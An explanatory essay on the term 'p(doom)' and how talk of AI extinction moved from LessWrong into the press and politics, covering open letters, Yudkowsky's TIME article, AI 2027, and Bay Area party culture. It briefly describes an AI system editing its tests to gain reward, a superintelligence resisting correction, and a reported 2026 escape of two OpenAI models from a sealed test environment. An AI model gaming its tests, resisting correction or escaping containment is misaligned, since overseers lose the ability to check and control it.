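# How talk of AI extinction spread from specialist forums to the press and the dinner table

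## What is someone asking when they ask for your p(doom)?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The expression started as shorthand among a small group of people worried about AI and later became small talk in the technology industry. In September 2026, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described it as a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

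In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for a disaster that strikes perhaps a tenth of the world's population but from which civilisation can recover.

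Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The central problem is alignment, which means making AI systems do what their designers or users intend. For example, if developers reward a system whenever its program passes a set of tests, the system may learn to edit the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goal might resist correction, and people might have no way to force it to change.

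Much of the early discussion took place in the rationalist community, a network around the online forum LessWrong whose members discuss reasoning and AI risk and like to state their beliefs as probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, puts his p(doom) above 95%. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many effective altruists concluded that preventing extinction was an unusually good use of both, and the movement has funded much of the work on AI risk. People move among these two communities and the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, for example, once led alignment research at OpenAI, later published his estimates of doom on LessWrong, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

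### From a forum comment to the press

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" appears to be a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Mathematicians write P(A) for the probability of an event A, so the joke is to treat the end of the world like a coin toss. The term was used mostly by rationalists and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

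That July, Australia's ABC News explained the term to a general audience. *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) defined it as a best guess at the likelihood that AI ultimately turns on humanity, whether of its own accord or because people deploy it that way. American explainers followed in December. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) described a scale from zero to 100 for how strongly a person believes that AI will eliminate humankind. Business Insider wrote that a high score marks someone as a "doomer", a person who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly.

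The three outlets define the term differently. ABC's definition includes human misuse of AI and does not require that everyone dies, whereas Fast Company's scale is about the elimination of humanity. Business Insider's definition hardly describes a probability, since a person can give a low number and still think the industry reckless. Bengio told ABC that even a 0.1% chance of doom would be enough for him to devote the rest of his life to preventing it.

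The "p" in p(doom) expresses a degree of belief, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a sports bet. If you think a team has a 20% chance of winning, you might bet against it at four to one, even if the two sides have never met. Such numbers can drift from day to day without any new evidence, but they show disagreement more clearly than words do. "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another.

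### Which doom, and by when

The best-known complaint about the term is Isaac King's LessWrong essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). King lists several things a speaker might mean: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, or that we die soon after someone builds superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work). A person who doubts that today's language models can ever become AGI will give a low answer to the near-term version, whether or not they think superintelligence would be hard to align.

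The question leaves at least four things unspecified: what outcome counts as doom, by what date, on what condition, and whether the answer assumes that people try to prevent it.

Christiano's estimates show how much a person's p(doom) depends on which outcome is meant. In April 2023, tired of being asked several different questions as if they were one, he published a list of his estimates.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
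|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
| AI takeover, total | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for other reasons such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, total | 20% |
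| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death by other routes, and 15% for futures that go wrong in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or commitments that humanity cannot undo. Christiano thought it quite possible that AI systems would seize control but leave most people alive. His 20% is for the death of "most humans", which means more than half, so his estimate for literal extinction would have to be lower.

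The figures reported for Christiano's p(doom) vary widely, but they could all describe one unchanged set of beliefs rather than growing fear. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a blog post from a few weeks before the list, gives 10–20%. Grey and Segerie give 46%, and Growiec and Prettner about 50%. Christiano himself warned that the figures deserved about half a significant digit, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

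The same confusion can hide a disagreement or make people seem to disagree when they don't. A commenter under King's essay imagines Alice, who says 90% because she expects humanity to lose power to AI, and Bob, who says 5% because he is thinking only of extinction. Bob puts the chance of losing power at 95% but considers it an acceptable tradeoff. Alice concludes that he thinks the future is safe. The LessWrong post *Taboo p(doom)* argues that two people with the same number would plausibly need to support different remedies if one pictured mass death and the other pictured humanity slowly and comfortably becoming irrelevant.

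Estimates also cover different periods. Christiano's ten years start when someone builds powerful AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, was counting from the present when he said in September 2026 that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Growiec and Prettner note that people typically mean extinction within the twenty-first century. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that a person can consistently give a high number for 2100 and a low one for 2030 if they think present methods will not reach AGI but that AGI, when it comes, will be hard to align.

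### If, and unless

Many alarming statements about AI are conditional. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. Axios included the condition when it quoted the sentence. Omitting it would have turned his statement into an unconditional prediction.

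One person can truthfully give several values of p(doom), depending on whether the question assumes superintelligence and what period it covers. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would have a 50% chance of ending in doom, and that there is a 20% chance of anyone building it in the next ten years. Their unconditional p(doom) for the decade is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. If they put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 90%, their p(doom) for that longer period is 45%. Both totals leave out doom from weaker AI. If that risk were 5% in the 80% of cases without superintelligence, it would add four percentage points to the ten-year figure.

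An estimate with an "unless" attached is harder to interpret. In replies to readers, Christiano explained that his estimates already allowed for people doing their best to avoid disaster. With no policy effort at all, he would put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 50% instead of 22%. One reader's figure of 95% or more seemed to describe the same case, but it assumed that whatever people tried would prove inadequate. Christiano conceded that "no effort" was a murky idea, since companies have their own reasons to want products that behave well. An activist who says 50% because nobody is acting and an official who says 20% because somebody will act may disagree only in their political predictions.

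Bengio's estimate reflects all of this. He told ABC News that he had arrived at about 20%, and the broadcaster listed the probabilities behind it: a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, a greater than 50% likelihood that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale, and a chance of "maybe 50 per cent" of holding off such attacks. ABC gave no exact value for the middle step, but a total of about 20% implies roughly 80%, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. At 50% the total would be 12.5%, and at 100% it would be 25%.

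By the same reasoning, the probability is 40% if human-level AI is assumed, and 50% if the attack is assumed too. Bengio's 20% is a forecast that allows for the technology arriving late or the defence working, so it measures something different from another person's estimate of what superintelligence would do once built.

Growiec and Prettner turn this sort of reasoning into a formula. They call AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans "transformative AI", and they use four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has gone the dangerous way or, in the last case, that alignment initially succeeded:

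- p₁: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, and humans can no longer interfere.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change or mistakes come to light.

Doom can then arrive by way of bad goals at the outset or good goals that later fail:

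p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every probability is set to 50%, as a person who claims to know nothing might do, the result is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also try a scenario in which transformative AI is certain, takeover and initial misalignment each have a 30% chance, and p₄ is 50%. That gives about 20%. The two totals are close, but they imply different risks once transformative AI exists. Dividing by p₁ gives roughly 38% in the first case and 20% in the second, so news that the technology had arrived would double the first person's p(doom) and leave the second person's unchanged.

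Growiec and Prettner attach the names of well-known people to their scenarios, but they chose the inputs themselves to match totals those people had given in public. Their formula also leaves out deliberate misuse by humans, which Bengio included.

### Should people stop using the term?

King thinks so, and not only because the term is ambiguous. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities odd, and that using them to press a claim that also sounds odd makes both easier to reject. Campaigners persuaded the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously, he writes, while keeping most of their probability estimates in academic settings. He also thinks the term has become tribal. Concerned people give a high number to show that they belong, their opponents call them "doomers", and neither habit helps anyone find out how large the risk is.

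He advises describing the exact event you mean to people who are comfortable with probability, and using ordinary language, such as "It's risky," with everyone else. One unconvinced commenter replied that people will answer a plain warning by saying that every technology is risky and we are still here, which brings the discussion back to probabilities. Another thought that believing AI might kill everyone sets a person apart far more than any jargon does.

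King is plainly right about the ambiguity, as Christiano's table shows. King's claims about persuasion are guesses, and he calls the essay "complete speculation", informed by a good deal of arguing on Twitter. Replacing the number with vague words can hide the same disagreements. A sentence that gives the outcome, date and assumptions along with the probability would be better than either, though awkward in casual conversation. An example is "I think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040, allowing for the precautions I expect."

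Outside the circle that coined the term, the effect of a p(doom) figure also depends on framing. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and it suggests what the problem is and who should act. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison makes the same figure look like a sign of a manufacturer's negligence rather than a researcher's uncertainty.

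Salience, or how important people consider an issue relative to others, is distinct from what they believe about it. A voter can think there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity and still care more about their electricity bill. Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction entered the mainstream conversation.

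## How did AI extinction get from specialist forums to the front page?

The fear predates the forums. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design better machines until they far surpassed human intelligence. Neither campaigned about it. The idea has since drawn wide public attention twice, briefly starting in 2014 and for longer starting in 2023. The second period included a lull but is still going.

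### The first wave

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued at length that a machine much cleverer than people could outmanoeuvre them whenever its goals conflicted with theirs. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk publicly expressed similar fears that year, and Bill Gates had done so by 2015. In January 2015 Hawking and Musk joined dozens of AI researchers in signing a mild, four-paragraph open letter. The signers hoped that AI might eradicate disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to keep it safe and controllable.

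The press could cite a serious book and some of the most famous people alive, but it had very little to show readers. The closest example was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016, but a program that plays Go doesn't seem frightening. After that, it was mostly specialists who discussed the subject. The *Timeline of AI safety* has entries for 2019 and 2020 on new research centres, one of which opened with a $55 million grant, and on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. Researchers argued over whether OpenAI should have published GPT-2 in full, but most other people had no reason to hear about it.

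The reasons press coverage faded are partly guesswork. The signers of the 2015 open letter had asked for research and got a good deal of it, so reporters had no refusal to write about. Readers who wondered whether machines were getting smarter also had no way to try one.

### The pause letter and the TIME article

That changed on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to anyone with a web browser. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. On 29 March, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 letter, published another. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures that day, including those of Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since reached 31,810.

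The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, or become minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction". The first work in its notes is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who are known for criticizing the harm language models do now. The letter looks like an attempt to unite everyone with any worry about AI behind a single demand.

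Debate then shifted to the letter's demand for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two days after the release, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had to explain that the organisers did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. The letter had already said much the same.

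Eliezer Yudkowsky would not sign the letter either, because he thought the signers had understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article that TIME published on the day of the letter's release, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and he wanted governments to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Futurism summarised his remedy as shutting everything down "by any means necessary".

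The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents in the White House briefing room. He began with the letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted regulation, and asked whether the administration would regulate (White House, 2023). Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to a blueprint for AI rights that the administration had published the previous October. Doocy then brought up an expert who, he said, thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. Reporters laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". He said that it sounded crazy, but asked whether it was. She replied that there was a comprehensive process and that the White House had "seen the letter".

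Yudkowsky's claim had changed a good deal in a day. He had written that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that everyone would die. Doocy left out both "most likely" and superhuman AI, and in his version everyone would die unless AI development stopped. Jean-Pierre answered his question about Yudkowsky's article as if it were about the letter, whose signers had not predicted that anyone would die.

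Coverage focused on Jean-Pierre's laugh. The Independent led its headline with it, in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), and Fox News reported its own reporter's exchange with her in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, later wrote that Jean-Pierre had laughed at the notion of extinction risk. The transcript supports a kinder reading, since her remark was about Doocy's delivery.

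Some writers took Yudkowsky seriously. Less than two weeks after the article came out, a BusinessWorld columnist opened *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) with the prediction that everyone would die, asked readers whether he had their attention now, and assured them that Yudkowsky was no "random Cassandra". Yudkowsky had argued on LessWrong for years that AI would kill everyone, but when a general magazine published his argument, it reached the White House overnight, though as a joke.

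### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose (2023) in his New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

The signatories' identities mattered more than their number. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, whereas few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the writers of the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed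 a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak had not signed either.

The organisers gathered these names by hand. They first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton. From there it reached the labs, where some employees signed it. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and he told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text. The sentence leaves little to object to because it includes no probability, date or account of how AI would kill anyone. Someone whose p(doom) is 1% can sign it alongside someone whose p(doom) is 95%, even if they disagree about what to do next.

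The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* offered a list of names rather than an argument. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 200 researchers at a lab each worry privately about extinction, but each believes that the other 199 would find the worry silly. All of them keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A public list can show them who else is worried, which Bostrom's book couldn't do even if it deepened the worry of everyone who read it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private, and said that even people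 in AI wrongly believed there were just a handful of doomers.

The statement was also news because of the executives who signed it. Roose remarked on how unusual it was for people to warn of grave risks from a technology they were racing to build. A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, but it is doubtful how far this one did. Meyer thought the statement appealed to executives largely because its lack of detail let them talk up the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance, yet the single sentence he now signed had little nuance itself. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the whole thing was a marketing ploy. The signatures are good evidence that by May 2023 the head of an AI lab could say "extinction" in public without embarrassment, though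 they give little indication of what he would sacrifice to prevent it.

Meyer also complained that the signers had directed attention to remote dangers and away from present ones such as propaganda and bias. Bender, whose paper is the first cited in the pause letter's notes, tweeted that the real harms were about corporations and the people in them, "not abt Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks responded to the lack of policy by saying that it would come later. "We need widespread acknowledgment of the stakes before we can have useful policy discussions," he wrote in an email quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*.

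### From the sentence to Bletchley Park

The New York Times put the statement on its front page. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. The pause letter, at about 600 words, would have been too long to read out.

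The Center for AI Safety's year-end review, *AISN #28* (2023), credited the statement with moving extinction risk firmly inside the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice publicly without seeming extreme. The center had organised the statement, so it was judging its own work, and the newsletter closed with an appeal for donations. The change in Washington is also hard to credit to the center's statement, because officials were already paying attention. Soon after the statement came out, the center contrasted Jean-Pierre's laughter in March with a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence. But the White House had released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. Roose reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month.

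The British case is stronger. On 26 October 2023 Sunak quoted the sentence in a speech explaining why he was holding an international AI Safety Summit, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Center for AI Safety says it was one of the main technical advisers on the summit's science track.

The Bletchley summit was easy for reporters to cover. It offered a famous house, a fixed date, arriving ministers and executives, and an evening when the prime minister interviewed Musk on stage. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not use the word "extinction". Such different governments could all sign only a phrase even vaguer than the one rival AI companies had accepted.

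### The lull and the return

No lab paused. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time with the Elders, a group of former world leaders, urging governments to act on existential threats. It drew 2,672 signatures, less than a tenth of the pause letter's total. The comparison is rough, because the new letter covered climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Still, few people signed, even though the organisers were experienced and had well-known backers.

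Governments were also changing their language. The follow-up to Bletchley, held in Seoul in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its title, and France called the next one, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Two months later, a story called *AI 2027* succeeded where the Elders' letter had failed. It is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander told readers they should listen to Kokotajlo because his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 could now pass for a slightly garbled history of them. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, is a superforecaster, someone with a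 proven record of accurate short-range predictions.

The specialist forums helped to launch *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's nonprofit built the website with Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Manuel posted the summary and asked readers to share it, especially with sceptics and people new to the subject. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that in the first few weeks almost a million people visited the website and 166,000 watched an interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on the conservative host Glenn Beck's show. Vance reportedly read the scenario, according to the wiki article *AI Futures Project*.

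The million visits show only curiosity, since a visit to a website may last ten seconds. Still, as a story, AI 2027 could supply the sequence of events and the date that the one-sentence statement had left out. But readers tend to remember one path and one year out of the many that the writers thought possible. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved some of their dates later, though 2027 remains in the title.

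In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. The book makes the same case that Yudkowsky had made in TIME. Its title sums up that case in six words, including the "if" that Doocy had left out, so people who never open the book still learn what it argues.

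The Future of Life Institute released a new 30-word statement on 22 October 2025. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be "done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The organisers mentioned human extinction only in a short preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that began with people losing their economic role. The number of signatures passed 15,000 on the first day. It was almost 65,000 in the institute's next monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and later reached 134,015.

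This time the news was the mix of people who had signed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) led with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Hinton and Bengio signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

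The organisers also gave reporters a poll in the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It found that only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned this into the claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95% must include people who had no opinion, and a person can want more regulation and still want superintelligence soon.

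| | Pause letter | TIME article | One-sentence statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 29 March 2023 | 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Demand | Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | Indefinite worldwide halt | None | Ban until safe and publicly supported |
| Extinction | Not named | The whole point | Named | Named in the preamble only |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Absent | Not applicable | All three signed | Absent |
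| Signatures | 31,810 | One author | Over 350 at release | 134,015 |

The heads of all three labs signed only the text that made no demand. It had by far the fewest names at release, yet prime ministers and presidents quoted it. The signature totals are not strictly comparable, because the two long lists grew for months or years through open web forms.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statements of May 2023 and October 2025 but not the pause letter, was at first glad that the letter existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he writes that this was a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened the better statement that followed, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though all of them had wanted a pause in 2023.

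The 2025 statement ran into similar trouble. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that nobody would enjoy signing a concrete plan for such a ban, since the ban would probably require a global body with enormous power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. He added that he would have kept quiet about a flat "never", but the "until proven safe" clause bothered him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

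### Did releases or campaigns carry the idea?

One explanation for the spread of extinction talk is that companies release more capable AI and people see for themselves what it can do. The other is that organised groups put letters, books and famous names in front of journalists.

The spring of 2023 fits both explanations. The pause letter came out 15 days after GPT-4 and set GPT-4 as the threshold for its pause, so there would have been no such letter without the release. But trying a chatbot does not automatically make people think about extinction. Roose wrote that recent language models had raised fears of misinformation and lost jobs, while Yudkowsky and the Center for AI Safety introduced the prospect of everyone dying. The best evidence for the campaigns' influence is that public speakers repeated the campaigners' wording, Doocy within a day and Sunak and von der Leyen within months.

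Greater capability alone drew little public attention in 2020. GPT-3 was a large advance on GPT-2, but it remained a subject for specialists. ChatGPT, which used a descendant of GPT-3, became a household name because anyone could use it. Judging by the Elders' letter, campaigning alone also did little in February 2024. Developers released new models steadily that year too, so neither capability nor campaigning explains the lull.

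After that, the timing of model releases explains less. By 2025 the labs were releasing models so often that almost any letter would have appeared within a few weeks of a launch. *AI 2027* and the October statement spread without relying on a particular launch, whereas the pause letter had relied on GPT-4's.

The two causes, model releases and campaigns, also reinforced each other. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and "obviously" no longer thought so. Progress in AI changed his mind, and his name then helped make the one-sentence statement news. Much of the new models' effect on the public probably came through a few such experts, whose alarm was easier to report than the models' abilities. If so, the releases created an audience for the warnings and convinced some experts, while the campaigns gave the press the word "extinction"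 and an occasion to print it.

Accidents may matter as much as either. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed test environment. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the labs since 2023. The latest, the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026, drew a far bigger response than the earlier ones.

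## Why do people in the tech sector ask each other for a number, and what shapes their answers?

People in the San Francisco Bay Area were already discussing extinction over dinner while campaigners were raising it with the press. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, hosts a well-known series of dinners in West Berkeley. A reporter who attended some of them around the end of 2023 wrote that guests at such gatherings might open a conversation by asking "What are your timelines?", meaning how soon you expect AI to reach certain abilities, or "What's your p(doom)?"

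At one dinner that November, Paul Crowley, a cryptographer, put his p(doom) "well above eighty per cent". The other guests, who included a quantum-computing expert and the head of a forecasting institute, were wary of naming a number and deferred to their host, Grace. She said she could narrow hers only to between 10% and 90%, because of her "deep confusion and uncertainty". She thought nearly everyone honest was equally confused. She said even a 10% chance of human extinction was obviously too high.

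Kevin Roose described p(doom) in the New York Times that December as a grim new metric for Silicon Valley. By mid-2025 he had his own number, and told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *media training (ft. kevin roose)* that it was "only 10%". He guessed that this made him an optimist "around these parts".

In *The doom scale*, which the Israeli business paper Calcalist ran in February 2026, AI startup executive Nicole Levin describes a party at a San Francisco mansion that ten tech workers share. Guests gave numbers for how likely they thought AI was to bring about "the end". Levin had heard the question many times in almost a year in Silicon Valley, and she compares it to a remark about the weather. Diana, a product manager, gave her own number as 35 and said that Kevin, a researcher at a big AI company, was at about 60. She then listed the numbers of people who weren't there: Elon Musk at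 20 to 30, Dario Amodei at 10 to 50 and Eliezer Yudkowsky at 95. When someone asked Levin again for hers, she felt she had to answer. She wondered whether "the end" meant extinction, mass unemployment or an economic crisis, and settled on "maybe twenty", mostly because she is an optimist by nature.

Sun has also studied the AI scene by going to its parties and conferences and holding hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at the frontier labs. She described this work to Zershaaneh Qureshi, a podcast host, in June 2026. She regularly asks the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, and almost everyone, whatever their politics, has said they have no idea. She was struck by how people treat those who worry about doom, and said that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

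These accounts are anecdotes from writers and insiders who move in the circles they describe and naturally remember the striking evenings. They show that the question is ordinary small talk in some houses in Berkeley and San Francisco, but not how often a typical Google engineer hears it, let alone a programmer in Ohio.

### What the question is for

People ask for a number partly for practical reasons. The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* points out that the question shows how familiar the other person is with the subject, and that the answer lets you ask "why?" Someone who replies "P of what?" needs an introduction, but someone who says 15% has probably met the arguments and can tell you which ones they doubt. Asking for a number is also a better icebreaker than asking a stranger to explain their views on machine intelligence, which could take a long time.

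Most people outside this circle don't have a number ready, so having one also shows that you belong to a group that has thought seriously about the risk. Roose and Isaac King, the critic of the term, both leaned towards reading p(doom) as this kind of social signal. That would explain why people keep asking even though they know the term is ambiguous. Levin noticed the ambiguity while answering and answered anyway, and she reports that everyone at the party understood that each person's number "doesn't really say much".

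Giving a number can also signal which camp a person belongs to. The doomers' main opponents call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, and want AI development to go as fast as possible. On social media, accelerationists put a fast-forward button beside their names, and doomers use a pause or stop button. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile on X, along with "p(Doom) = 0". Zero is hard to defend as an estimate, since it would mean that no conceivable evidence could make him worry, but it clearly shows which side he is on. An expert survey that Growiec and Prettner cite also found two camps, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent.

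The question had reached Congress by December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by talking about "preventing doomsday scenarios" and then asked each person in the room for their p(doom). One attendee, Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that ideas too strange for San Francisco were now coming from the Senate majority leader.

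Some of the most worried people dislike the habit of swapping numbers. A footnote in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to trading baseball cards. The footnote argues that people who swap numbers at parties soon forget that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field. It also warns that the numbers could be self-fulfilling. If most pessimists mean that people could prevent the disaster but won't, and everyone else hears that nobody could, the numbers might discourage people from trying to prevent it.

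Some evidence supports the charge that people don't act on the numbers they give. In August 2023, in a talk before a private screening of *Oppenheimer*, the quantum-computing expert Michael Nielsen told a Bay Area audience about meeting a senior person at a well-known AI startup who had a p(doom) of 50%. Nielsen wondered how someone who believed that could go on building the technology. The answer he got was "In the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car."

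Diana made a similar point about Kevin, who had bought a Tesla the same week he was telling people his number was 60. She said maybe he didn't really believe it. But a car is a reasonable thing to buy if you expect the world to end in ten years, and Levin writes that people with high numbers spend freely and tell their relatives not to save. A large pension contribution would be better evidence that Kevin didn't believe his number. Nielsen's acquaintance may have fully believed his own number and cared more about the house.

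Levin goes further and claims that these conversations steer billions of dollars, because investors take their beliefs from the engineers and researchers who go to the parties. Her examples are Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion without a product, and OpenAI, worth over $300 billion when she wrote. But she names no investor who chose between them because of a p(doom), and there are simpler explanations for why people invest in OpenAI.

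### Which answers are respectable

By custom, people in the tech sector are expected to answer with a percentage. Axios calls this a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds utterly foreign to most people. Some outsiders are more critical, and The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls it "pseudo-scientific".

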